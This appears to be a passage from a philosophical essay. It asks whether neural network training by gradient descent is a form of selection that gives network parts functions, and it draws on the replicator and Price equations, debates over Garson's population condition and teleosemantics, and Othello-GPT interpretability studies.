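They proved that, as the mutations become very small, the weights follow gradient descent with random noise. Averaged over many runs, the noise cancels out, leaving ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of *βσ*²/2, where *σ* is the typical size of a mutation. For example, if *β* is 10 and *σ* is 0.01, the learning rate is 0.0005. If the procedure never accepts a rise in the loss, the weights still move downhill on average, but their typical step size no longer depends on the steepness of the slope. Simulations showed the same correspondence in shallow and deep networks with mutations of realistic size.

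This procedure needs no population beyond the current network and its latest mutant. Whitelam and colleagues note that more complicated evolutionary schemes, such as those that alter a network's layout, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. But where the result holds, two networks could reach nearly the same weights along nearly the same path even though only one of them has thousands of rejected mutants in its history. The other was trained by backpropagation, which calculated the effect of a small change to each weight without running the worse alternatives.

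A theorist who insists on actual rivals could consistently attribute functions to the parts of the first network and not the second, because historical theories already allow identical things to have different functions, as in the Swampman case. But nothing Swampman's heart did helps explain why he has one, whereas in both networks the effect on the loss helps explain the weights. Anyone who accepts Garson's argument that explaining a part's presence matters more than copying should find it hard to say why the rejected mutants determine whether the parts have functions.

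### The replicator equation beside the gradient step

The standard mathematical model of selection is the replicator equation. Let *x*ᵢ be the share of a population that belongs to type *i*, and *f*ᵢ the fitness of that type. Then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f), \qquad \bar f = \sum_j x_j f_j$$

A type grows if its fitness is above the population's average. Harper and Safyan (2020), in *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics*, set this beside the equation for an ordinary gradient step on the same shares:

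$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} f_k$$

The gradient version compares each type's fitness with the plain average over the *n* types and does not multiply by the type's present share. Suppose that a type with fitness 2 makes up 1 per cent of a population and the rest belongs to one other type with fitness 1. The population's average fitness is 1.01, so on the replicator equation the rare type's share grows at a rate of 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. On the gradient equation, the plain average is 1.5 and the share grows at a rate of 0.5. If the rare type is absent, the replicator rate is zero but the gradient rate is still 0.5, so a gradient step can introduce a new type, whereas selection can only multiply existing ones.

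Computer scientists have a family of learning methods, called multiplicative weights, that do work like selection. The learner keeps a weight for each option and multiplies it by a larger factor the better the option performs. In one version, with a step of size *δ*, the new share is

$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{1+\delta f_i}{1+\delta \bar f}$$

*On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) points out that this is mathematically the same as a standard model of competition between genotypes. The zebras whose ratio of striped to plain grew by a factor of 1.1 each generation followed a rule of this kind. *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (2016) reports that Chastain and colleagues went further in 2014, describing evolution itself as a coordination game that a multiplicative-weights algorithm solves.

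Even here, the match depends on which version of the method is used. Another version multiplies by an exponential factor, and both approach the replicator equation as the steps shrink. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos studied them in simple games where each of two options gets worse as more players choose it. The biological version settled down at every step size, but the exponential version almost always became chaotic once the steps were large enough.

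An ordinary gradient step, by contrast, adds a correction to a weight without multiplying it by the weight's present size. That looks like a clear dividing line between training and selection, but it depends on which quantities we write down. Amid and Warmuth (2020), in *Reparameterizing Mirror Descent as Gradient Descent*, consider a weight *w* that equals *u*²/4 for some other number *u*. If ordinary gradient descent acts on *u*, then in the limit of very small steps

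$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{u}{2}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \quad\text{and so}\quad \frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{u}{2}\,\frac{du}{dt} = -\eta\,w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The same process is additive in *u* and multiplicative in *w*. Amid and Warmuth leave open how closely the two forms match when the steps are not tiny.

Networks with more than one layer have something like this built in. Suppose that a signal passes through a weight *u* and then a weight *v*, so that the whole path has strength *w* = *uv*. Gradient descent on *u* and *v* changes the strength at a rate of

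$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,(u^2+v^2)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

A path therefore hardly grows when both its weights are near zero, however useful it would be, but grows quickly when they are larger. *Optimization by Reparametrization* (2026) proves more generally that, in two-layer networks of simple linear units, gradient descent acts on the combined weights as a generalised form of mirror descent. Mirror descent is a family of methods that includes both ordinary gradient steps and multiplicative ones. The growth of a path in an ordinary network can thus depend on its existing strength, which partly resembles selection.

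A different piece of mathematics seems to put training and evolution under one law. The Price equation, which biologists use to divide up evolutionary change, concerns the average value of a trait in a population:

$$\Delta\bar\theta = \sum_i (\Delta q_i)\,\theta_i + \sum_i q_i'\,(\Delta\theta_i)$$

Here *θ*ᵢ is the trait value of type *i*, *q*ᵢ is its frequency before the change and *q*ᵢ′ is its frequency afterwards. The left-hand sum is the change due to some types becoming more common, and the right-hand sum is the change due to the types themselves altering. Suppose a particular weight is 0.4 in half of a population of networks and 0.6 in the other half. If the second half grows to three quarters of the population, the average rises from 0.50 to 0.55 although no network has changed. Gradient descent can also move the weight of a single network from 0.50 to 0.55, but that network's frequency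 is 1 before and after, so all the change falls under the right-hand sum and, on a literal reading of the equation, none of it is selection.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, connects the two by letting the population shrink towards a single point. He shows that many kinds of learning then share the form

$$\Delta\theta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}$$

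where **f** is the push towards better performance, **M** sets how far that push moves the parameters in each direction, **b** covers influences such as momentum, and **ξ** is noise. In natural selection, **M** records how much the population varies. If no animal differs in some trait, selection cannot shift that trait even if a change would help greatly. In plain gradient descent, **M** is just the learning rate in every direction, so no variation is necessary.

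This similarity is real, but it can't show that gradient descent is a kind of selection. Frank describes the law as a way of partitioning change, not as an empirical hypothesis. It also covers Bayesian updating and Newton's method for finding the top of a curve, and few people would conclude that Newton's method gives functions to the numbers it adjusts.

### Two weights and one error

A network with two weights is small enough to show when parts of a network affect each other's growth. It receives two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each of which is 1 or −1 equally often, and its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The correct answer is always *x*₁, so the ideal weights are 1 and 0. The inputs have correlation *r*: at *r* = 0 they are unrelated, and at *r* = 0.8 they agree nine times in ten. If the loss is half the average squared error, it works out as

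$$L = \tfrac12\left[(1-w_1)^2 + w_2^2 - 2r(1-w_1)w_2\right]$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient descent makes these changes:

$$\Delta w_1 = 0.1\,[(1-w_1) - r\,w_2], \qquad \Delta w_2 = 0.1\,[r(1-w_1) - w_2]$$

Each bracket measures how strongly the remaining error goes along with that weight's input. Both weights start at 0.5.

| Correlation | After 1 step | After 20 steps | Steps to reach about (0.94, 0.06) |
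|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0 | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.94, 0.06) | 20 |
| *r* = 0.8 | (0.51, 0.49) | (0.67, 0.33) | 104 |

In both rows, *w*₁ gains exactly what *w*₂ loses, but this doesn't show that the weights are competing. At *r* = 0 they aren't, because the terms that contain *r* vanish and neither weight appears in the other's formula. The gains and losses match there only because of where the weights started.

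We can check this by starting *w*₂ at 0 instead of 0.5. When the inputs are unrelated, *w*₁ still goes to 0.55 on the first step. When their correlation is 0.8, *w*₁ now goes to 0.55 instead of 0.51, so starting *w*₂ at 0.5 had made *w*₁ increase less. Because *x*₂ usually agrees with *x*₁ in this case, a large *w*₂ already produces much of the right answer and leaves less error for *w*₁ to correct.

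In the second case, *w*₂ also grows from zero, which a type in the replicator equation cannot do. It rises to 0.04 on the first step because *x*₂ is a fairly good guide to the answer, reaches about 0.17 around the thirteenth step, and then slowly falls back towards zero as *w*₁ takes over. A weight of zero has no effect on the output, so nothing *w*₂ had done can explain its first increase. It increases because a positive weight *would* lower the loss. From the next step onwards, its actual contribution to the output helps determine how it changes. Training usually starts from random weights that are not exactly zero, so actual contributions help shape most of a component's history, but the example shows that gradient descent can favour a component before it has had any effect.

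### Rocks and populations

Whether it matters that two parts affect each other depends on Garson's population requirement, which he introduced to avoid assigning functions to rocks. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, yet nobody thinks that resisting erosion is the function of their hardness, or that a hard rock malfunctions if it erodes anyway. Garson first replied that the members of a population must affect one another's chances of lasting, and one rock's slow erosion doesn't make another erode faster.

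Critics then changed the example until the rocks met Garson's condition. Neander imagined a pile of rocks that grind against each other in the waves, so the hard ones help wear down the soft ones. Garson replied that each member of a population must interact with many others, and a rock in a pile touches only its neighbours. Peter Schulte responded with a rockfall, in which many rocks smash into each other on the way down a mountain. Conley suggested leaving rocks in a rock tumbler for a long time, which gives every rock a chance to hit every other.

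Schulte also proposed a repair that requires members of a population to compete, in the sense that one harms another by doing the very thing that benefits itself. An animal that outruns another to a piece of food meets this requirement, but a hard rock that hits a soft one does not, because it gains nothing and even wears itself down a little.

Garson accepts the idea but not the wording. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking harms others by doing something that benefits itself, but it is not competing with them, because competitors must compete *over* something. Garson also sees no reason to exclude cooperation, since animals at a pool can help each other reach the water as well as get in each other's way. In 2024, he defined a population as individuals of one type that affect each other's prospects because each one's use of a common resource affects the others' ability to use it. Rocks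 in a tumbler are not a population by this definition because they share no such resource.

Not everyone thinks that selection needs interaction. Pierrick Bourrat cites the biologist Richard Lewontin, who counted it as natural selection when two strains of bacteria multiply at different speeds in a test tube without affecting each other. Bourrat therefore finds Garson's choice of definition arbitrary, and he would rather let rocks have functions and treat them as uninteresting cases. Garson replies that interactions between individuals are facts about the world, whereas somebody has to decide where to draw a boundary around "the wolves of Idaho". He doesn't want functions to depend on anyone's decisions, so he ties them to populations whose members interact.

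### Whether weights meet the revised condition

The two weights with unrelated inputs are like rocks on a beach or Lewontin's bacteria. One grows and the other shrinks, but neither affects the other, so they do not form a population on Garson's definition. If their inputs are correlated, they come much closer to meeting it. They are individuals of the same type and share a resource, the remaining error. A weight grows by correcting errors correlated with its input, and when the inputs overlap, each weight removes some of the error that the other could have corrected.

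Overlap of this kind is common in large networks, because many components contribute to the same output and the loss depends on their combined effect. So many components of real networks probably interact in the way Garson requires, although two components that don't overlap may not.

One objection is that error is an odd sort of resource. A mouse needs food to stay alive, but a weight persists without error and just stops changing when the error reaches zero. Training also never eliminates a weight. At the end of training, *w*₂ still exists as a number close to zero, whereas a synapse that loses the competition in a newborn rat withdraws from the muscle. Garson denies that strengthening a connection is enough to give it a function, and a difference in strength between two weights may not be enough either.

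Both parts of the objection are weaker when training includes weight decay, a common addition that shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the decay rate is 0.5, a weight that does nothing useful keeps 95 per cent of its size after each step and less than 1 per cent after a hundred. A useful weight avoids this only because shrinking it would increase the loss, so the gradient pushes it back up. This push depends on continuing error, and a component that no longer receives it shrinks towards zero. Engineers sometimes also prune a network by deleting its smallest weights. With these additions, gradient descent comes much closer to differential retention.

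It is less clear that meeting Garson's condition should matter much. He mentions the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner's example of a machine that duplicates any ball bearing that falls into one of its gaps. Smooth bearings fall in more often, so they become more common, yet their smoothness does not seem to have a function. But if each gap holds only one bearing at a time, the bearings share a limited resource and keep each other from using it, so the revised definition would give their smoothness a function.

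This condition also has the odd result that *w*₁ could get a function from training, on Garson's definition, when the two inputs are correlated but not when they are unrelated. In both cases, *w*₁ grows because it passes on the input that gives the right answer, and that explains its final size. The explanation is simpler when the inputs are unrelated. If what matters is that an effect explains the presence of its cause, the correlation should make no difference.

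A defender of functions in networks could instead follow Shea, who counts learning from feedback as a stabilising process and does not require rivals. This account still excludes the rocks, because nothing measures how well a rock is doing and adjusts it accordingly. But it makes calling training "selection" optional, and the defender must explain why learning from feedback should count as a stabilising process. Alternatively, the defender could attribute derived functions to the weights, since these do not depend on a population.

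### Evidence that components compete

Whether components compete in practice is partly an empirical question. An early idea that seemed relevant was the lottery ticket hypothesis of 2018, which holds that a large network contains small subnetworks, or "winning tickets", that can reach about the same accuracy as the whole network when trained alone. Researchers find them by training the full network, pruning it and training what is left from the start again. The finding doesn't show that tickets compete during training, though the name suggests it, because a subnetwork that does as well alone may not have been competing with the rest of the network.

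Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, looked for competition more directly. They trained small networks to do addition as on a clock face, where nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. Such a network learns to arrange the numbers around circles, each with a frequency that determines the order of the numbers. On a clock with 59 numbers there are 29 possible circles, and the random starting weights contain traces of all of them. After training with strong weight decay, usually only three to five circles remained and the others had shrunk to almost nothing.

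A circle was more likely to survive if it was large at the start. Across ten sets of starting values with fifty runs each, initial size and survival rate had a correlation of 0.85. When the researchers changed the starting size of only one circle, it nearly always survived if they made it much larger than the others and rarely survived if they made it much smaller. Circles that grew faster, or shrank more slowly, in the first few steps also had an advantage.

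Networks that used more numbers to represent each symbol kept more circles. Ding and colleagues compare this to a habitat that supports more species because it has more resources. They also found that simple equations, in which some pairs of circles hindered each other and others helped each other, described the circles' rise and fall well. The network needed several circles to work together. It could not do the task when the researchers removed all but one, and its loss was still high with two but close to zero with three. Garson's revised definition allows this mixture of help and hindrance.

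The study is good evidence that training retains some components and lets similar ones disappear, but weaker evidence that the survivors were retained because of what they did. The circles are equivalent ways of arranging the same numbers, so none is better suited to addition than another, and the survivors' main advantage was a head start. If two patterns of stripes deterred flies equally well, and one became universal because it was more common to begin with, selection would explain why zebras are striped but not why they have that pattern. Similarly, helping with addition can explain why the network has circles, but perhaps not why it has *these* circles. A larger circle may also have contributed more to the output from the start, in which case its head start worked partly through its effect on the loss.

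One finding fits the ecological picture less well. The researchers built starting weights in which two circles were large and the rest were nearly absent. The largest always survived, but the network sometimes revived one of the tiny circles rather than the second largest, which the researchers could not explain.

Goldstein and Levinstein also describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on the same kind of task. The network first memorised the answers in its training data and did badly on new sums. It then learned a general method based on circles, did well on new sums, and afterwards lost the components it had used for memorising. The general method had a different effect from the components it replaced, which makes this a better parallel to selection than one circle outlasting another.

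*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) derives exact equations for learning in a simplified class of networks, linear networks with gates that switch pathways on and off. It describes learning as a race that tends to favour representations that different pathways can share. Pathways can race without holding each other back, just as *w*₁ and *w*₂ do when their inputs are unrelated. The race becomes competition in Garson's sense only if the faster pathway removes error that the slower one would otherwise have corrected.

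### When whole networks are selected

Some ways of producing a network do involve a population of networks, and there is less doubt that these are forms of selection.

| Procedure | Source of the variants | What the procedure discards | What the feedback adjusts or ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Slopes calculated for each weight | Nothing | Each weight separately |
| Mutating one network | Random changes to all the weights | Most mutants that raise the loss, if *β* is large | The whole network |
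| Evolution strategies | Random samples around a central set of weights | Samples that perform badly | Whole networks |
| Choosing a checkpoint | Versions saved during training | Every version but the chosen one | Whole networks |

Frank uses CMA-ES to illustrate evolution strategies. It draws many sets of parameters at random around a central set, then tests and ranks them. It moves the centre towards the best sets, with the highest-ranked having the most influence. It also adjusts the spread of the next samples so they vary more in directions where performance changes smoothly and less where it curves sharply. In nature, strong selection tends to use up the variation it depends on, and CMA-ES avoids this by keeping the samples spread out.

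CMA-ES averages several samples to get the next centre, so no individual sample survives. Simpler evolutionary algorithms instead copy the best networks, mutate the copies and discard the rest. This process satisfies even the traditional theory of function, which requires copying, so Garson's extension is unnecessary here.

But selection among whole networks is less precise than gradient descent about individual parts. In the two-weight network with unrelated inputs, suppose a mutation raises *w*₁ from 0.50 to 0.52 and *w*₂ from 0.50 to 0.51. The change to *w*₂ is harmful, since its ideal value is 0, and gradient descent would have lowered it. But the loss still falls, from 0.25 to about 0.245, so selection on the whole network keeps both changes. Over many mutations, useful changes accumulate and harmful ones tend to disappear, but any particular part may have survived only because it was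 in a good network. The same problem arises in biology, where some genes spread because they sit close to useful ones.

Choosing a checkpoint, a version of a network saved during training, is a simpler form of selection. If developers can release only one, the checkpoints compete for a limited resource in Garson's sense. But as with choosing among separately trained models, the choice does not explain why a circuit formed. If every checkpoint has the same curve detector, the choice cannot make the detector more common either. Gradient descent built the detector without discarding any rival networks, so although checkpoint choice most clearly counts as selection, it explains the least about what is inside this network.

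## Which effect a network part was selected for

If gradient descent selects, or comes close enough to selection to create functions, then training explains why an image classifier has a curve detector. But the detector has many effects. It responds to curves, raises the probability of some labels, lowers the loss and slightly warms the processor. To say what it is *for*, we have to say which of these effects explain why training kept it.

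### Selection of and selection for

Sober illustrated the difference between selection *of* and selection *for* with a toy tube that contains balls of several sizes and is divided by discs with holes in them. When a child turns the tube over, only the smallest balls fall all the way through. Balls of the same size have the same colour, and the smallest are green. There is selection *of* green balls, because they reach the bottom, but selection *for* smallness, because a ball's size determines whether it fits through the holes.

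This distinction rules out side effects as functions, such as the heat that a network's parts produce. The loss doesn't depend on heat, so training can't favour a weight for producing it. The distinction helps less when two descriptions of what a part does both include something that affected the loss.

### Flies, food or small dark things

When something small and dark moves across a frog's field of view, certain cells in the frog's visual system fire and the frog snaps at it. The thing is usually a fly, so snapping usually gets the frog food. Philosophers disagree about whether the firing represents a fly, food, or just something small, dark and moving.

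The philosopher Jerry Fodor, a leading critic of teleosemantics, supposed that all flies, and only flies, in a frog's environment are small, dark and moving. Snapping at flies is then exactly as adaptive as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so Fodor concluded that we could describe the function of the frog's detector either way. The choice of description affects what counts as a mistake. When a frog snaps at a pellet that an experimenter has fired past it, the frog has made an error if its detector signals flies, but not if it signals small, dark, moving things.

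The usual reply is that selection-for is a causal notion, so two features that always occur together can still differ in what they cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this does not settle the frog's case. The prey's look sets off the cells and its nutrients keep the frog alive, so both helped cause the selection of the detector. That would be true even in a pond full of pellets. A theory of content therefore has to specify which of these causes matters.

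Millikan determines what a frog's signal means by looking at the signal's consumer, here the mechanism that catches prey. That mechanism helped past frogs survive only when there was food where they snapped, so the signal means that there is frog food. Neander looks instead at the system that produces the signal. A frog's visual system doesn't respond to nutritional value, so it can't have been selected for doing so. It was selected for responding to things that are small, dark and moving, and this is what its signal means. A frog can still be wrong on this theory, as when frogs with certain kinds of brain damage snap at an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor dark.

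Other philosophers have proposed further contents, and these disagree about particular snaps.

| Proposal | What the signal means | Snapping at a pellet | Snapping at a small dark moth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | Mistaken | Correct |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | Correct | Correct |
| Nicholas Agar | Small, dark, moving frog food | Mistaken | Correct |
| Manolo Martínez | Something like a fly | Mistaken | Mistaken |

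Critics object that Millikan's rule puts too much into the content. Catching a fly benefited a frog only if the fly was free of disease and no crow was waiting nearby, so perhaps the frog's signal means "healthy fly, no crow". Paul Pietroski invented a case to show how far the content given by the rule can be from what a creature responds to. The kimu are colour-blind animals until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, and climb a hill every morning to see something red. The mutation spreads only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf this way. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Neander's theory gives the more natural answer, that the state means red. But her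 theory covers only perception, and doesn't yet explain thoughts about things that can't have caused them, such as tomorrow.

Papineau used to hold that the frog's signal has no determinate content, because he thought a human belief gets its content from the desires it helps to satisfy, and frogs do not have separate beliefs and desires. He later gave this view up, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karl Bergman defended a similar one in 2021. Bergman compares the indeterminacy to ordinary vagueness and thinks there are good reasons to expect that human beliefs do not share it. Accepting indeterminacy seems reasonable for frogs, because we can describe both what the cells respond to and what the response achieved, and little in the study of frogs depends on calling only one of these the content.

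Fodor went further in a 2010 book with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. They argued that the theory of natural selection cannot determine which of two linked traits was selected for, for example whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings. Telling them apart requires a fact about what would have happened if a bear could have had only one of the traits, as in a green Arctic. A breeder can supply such a fact by intending to select one trait, but natural selection involves no intentions. Critics, including Philip Kitcher and Ned Block, replied that causation is enough: if a dark colour saved moths from birds, there was selection for dark colour, and no further mechanism is needed to identify it. Fodor accepted that Sober's toy selects for size, but only because we know how the toy works. He thought that no comparable mechanism held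 for every case of natural selection.

Even if Fodor was right about evolution, gradient descent looks more like the toy. Its rule is explicit, and anyone with the data and the weights can calculate how much each feature contributed to each update. So by Fodor's own standard, there should be a fact about what training selected for whenever two features contribute differently. It is harder to say what training selected for when they contribute exactly the same amount.

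### Features that never come apart

The network with two weights shows what happens then. Suppose that every wolf in the training pictures stands in snow and every dog stands on grass. The input *x*₁ is 1 for a wolf's outline and −1 for a dog's, and *x*₂ is 1 for snow and −1 for grass. The two inputs are always equal, so their correlation is 1 and the equations become

$$L = \tfrac12\,(1-w_1-w_2)^2, \qquad \Delta w_1 = \Delta w_2 = 0.1\,(1-w_1-w_2)$$

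Both weights change by the same amount at every step. If *w*₁ starts at 0.3 and *w*₂ at 0.1, each rises by 0.06 on the first step, and they end up at 0.6 and 0.4. If they start the other way round, they end up at 0.4 and 0.6. Both networks have a loss of zero, but given a wolf on grass, the first outputs 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, on the wolf side, and the second outputs −0.2, on the dog side. Only the random starting weights explain this difference, because nothing that either weight did in training favoured one feature, outlines or snow, over the other.

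The snow weight lowered the loss by passing on information about snow, just as the outline weight did with outlines, so each weight has a fairly clear function. Responding to snow is therefore not a side effect, unlike the heart's thumping. But it is unclear what the output, which adds their contributions together, is for detecting.

Neander's and Millikan's theories disagree about this case too. The output responds to both outlines and snow, and training favoured both responses, so on Neander's approach it means something like "wolf-shaped thing in snow". On Millikan's, it means whatever had to be true for the output to match the label, which is that there was a wolf if the labellers looked at the animals, or snow if they looked at the ground. Every number in the two training runs would be the same, yet the outputs would mean different things. Millikan can accept this, since historical theories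 already let identical things differ in function. But Fodor could fairly say that a mind has settled the content after all, because it now depends on what the labellers had in mind.

A single picture of a wolf on grass would bring the correlation below 1, and with enough steps the outline weight would dominate, as it did when the two inputs agreed nine times in ten. So the problem is serious only for features that coincide throughout training, or differ so rarely that training stops before the difference has much effect. Some features would coincide in any data, such as having three sides and having three angles. Fodor also used this pair against teleosemantics. One reply is that if the two have all the same causal powers, they are a single property under two names.

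### From lowering the loss to tracking a hidden cause

A part can also have a chain of effects, each helping bring about the next. In an example of Neander's, a changed haemoglobin molecule let antelopes take up more oxygen. They could then live on higher ground with better pasture, so they were healthier and left more offspring. The molecule was selected for all of these effects. Similarly, a part of a language model might register that a quotation is still open. This raises the probability of a closing mark, which improves the prediction of the next token and so lowers the loss.

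These descriptions are compatible, because the part lowers the loss by improving predictions and improves predictions by keeping track of quotations. But every useful part lowered the loss, so the more specific descriptions are more informative. Biologists similarly say the heart is for pumping blood, although selection favoured pumping only because it helped animals survive and reproduce.

The real competition between candidate functions is at the start of the causal chain, over what a part responds to. In football commentary, the score is a hidden cause of the words, because it affects what commentators say next even when they don't mention it. A model trained on commentary might have a part that seems to track the score but only counts the word "goal". If the count always matched the score in the training text, a part that tracked the score would predict no better than one that counted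 the word. If the text included disallowed goals, the part that tracked the score would predict better, and training could favour it for that reason.

The part can respond to the score only through words, but this doesn't make the words its content. Neander faced the same problem with vision, since an eye responds to a fly only by responding to light. She answered that the visual system was selected for responding to light as a means of responding to objects. Similarly, the network part could have been selected for responding to words as a means of responding to the score. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that pre-training may select for states that track the world in this way in limited domains. The most direct tests of this use a board game.

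### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. So whether a move is legal depends on every disc along several lines. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "C5, D6". They did not give it the rules or show it a board. Each of its 60 tokens stood for a square that is empty at the start, and nothing in the input indicated which squares are neighbours.

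One version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because another network, trained without any games that began with C5 (one of the four possible openings), still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent on games that included that opening.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes, small separate classifiers that predict from the network's activations whether each square is black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. Probes with an extra layer were wrong as little as 1.7 per cent of the time. On a network with random weights, the same kind of probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time.

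A probe can succeed even if the network does not use the information. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then let the network continue. They counted the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed, judged by the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce.

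*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a more complex probe may be computing the board state itself rather than reading it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this worry in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained linear probes to label each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. Accuracy rose from 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent. They could then flip a disc in the network's internal board by adding a fixed vector to its activations, with an average of 0.10 errors.

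This result also bears on selection, because training could separate coding discs by colour from coding them as "mine" or "yours". The rules treat the two colours alike, so the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, and black is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. The network codes discs as "mine" or "yours", which is the distinction that matters for legal moves.

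### How much of the board the network tracks

The interventions show that the board representation plays a role in the trained network's predictions, but not that training favoured the representation *because* it tracked the board. Some of the network's behaviour suggests that it also relies on something simpler. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game onwards, the network often computed the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read off the whole board. Late in the game there are few empty squares and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule might be enough. But the network still used the board representation in late positions, since changing it changed the predicted moves, with only 0.112 errors on average.

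Later studies disagree. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that they all learn the layout of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. But Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, argue that such networks are organised around the set of legal next moves rather than the board.

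Vafa and colleagues gave trained networks small new tasks in which the right answer, 0 or 1, depended only on the board, then looked at how the networks extended what they had learned to other games. A network that relied on the board should treat two games alike if they have reached the same position. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.703 and an untrained one scored 0.708. The trained transformer also tended to give the same answer for different boards that allowed the same moves. When the researchers trained a network to output the board itself, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

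These results concern learning a new task rather than predicting Othello moves, so they don't overturn the evidence from the interventions. But they do identify a plausible alternative for what training favoured, which is tracking only what determines the legal moves. A network that did this would have had the same loss at each move as one that tracked all the discs. However, the training games continue, and a disc that doesn't affect the legal moves now may affect them ten moves later.

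### Tracing a feature to the training signal

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, worked out where the signal for such discs comes from. They took a network's internal state at one position in a sequence and divided the gradient into three parts that add up to the whole:

- The *direct* part comes from using that state to predict the very next token.
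- The *pre-cached* part comes from later positions, which can draw on the state through attention.
- The *shared* part comes from everything else. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so training that improves those weights elsewhere also changes the state here.

They then trained an Othello network, found the directions that represented each square, and reran the training with the same data in the same order. At each step they calculated how far each part of the gradient moved the network towards its final representation of the square. The table gives their 95 per cent confidence intervals for the totals. A positive number means the part helped.

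| Source of the signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

This helps reconcile the earlier findings. The network represents squares more accurately when they affect the next move, because only those squares get a direct signal. It still represents the other squares better than chance, partly because they will be useful later and partly because the same weights compute them at positions where they matter.

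For a selected-effects theorist, the rows correspond to different kinds of history. Pre-caching gives a state a function whose benefit is delayed, like that of fat stored for winter. Sharing looks more like the case of male nipples, which exist because the same developmental process builds useful ones in women. If sharing is the explanation, some of what the network represents at a given move is a by-product, but only if the part we ask about is the state at one position. If we ask about the shared weights instead, their function may be to compute the board at every position, and then there is no by-product.

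Rofin and colleagues describe their work as a move away from a "teleological perspective", meaning one that explains a feature by its place in the finished algorithm. On an etiological theory, however, a teleological explanation depends on the history of the gradient. Their method starts with the features present at the end of training, so it misses any that were useful early on and then disappeared. It also would not distinguish two features that helped with the same predictions, because it shows only which predictions each feature helped with.

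### By-products and leftovers in a finished network

In her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn, criticised the habit of examining only finished models. She compared it to studying animals as if they had always existed in their present form. Researchers who look only at the final network may assume that a structure is there because of what it now does, when it is a side effect of training or a remnant of an earlier stage.

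Some neurons in image classifiers fire almost exclusively for one category. Researchers had found that switching off such neurons in a trained network did little harm, so it was unclear why the neurons were there. In 2023, Omkar Ranadive and colleagues followed them through training. The neurons appeared in the first few passes through the data, when switching them off did hurt the network, and then became less common but did not disappear. Preventing them from forming early on also damaged the final network, while suppressing them later made little difference. The neurons are left over from early training, which researchers could not have learned from the finished network alone.

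Whether such neurons still have their function depends on the etiological theory. Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith count only recent selection, so on their view the neurons lose their function once training stops maintaining them. On a theory that counts any past selection, the neurons keep the function of recognising their category.

The opposite mistake is also possible. When an owner puts a finished model to a new use, a part may be useful for something training never favoured.

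### Changing the course of training

The most direct way to find out what a part was selected for is to interfere while it is forming. Angelica Chen and colleagues did this in 2023 with models like BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in missing words. In such models, some attention heads specialise in particular grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. The researchers found that this specialisation appears in a short window during which the loss falls steeply, and that the model's grammatical ability improves soon afterwards.

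The timing suggests that training favoured the specialised heads because they helped with grammar, but both changes might have had a common cause. The researchers therefore added a term to the loss that penalised the specialisation. Models that could not develop it did not acquire normal grammatical abilities. But models in which it was suppressed only briefly, early in training, ended up better than ordinary ones. The specialised heads seem to crowd out other useful ways of predicting words. These results are good evidence that the heads affected what the network learned, and they add to the evidence that components compete.

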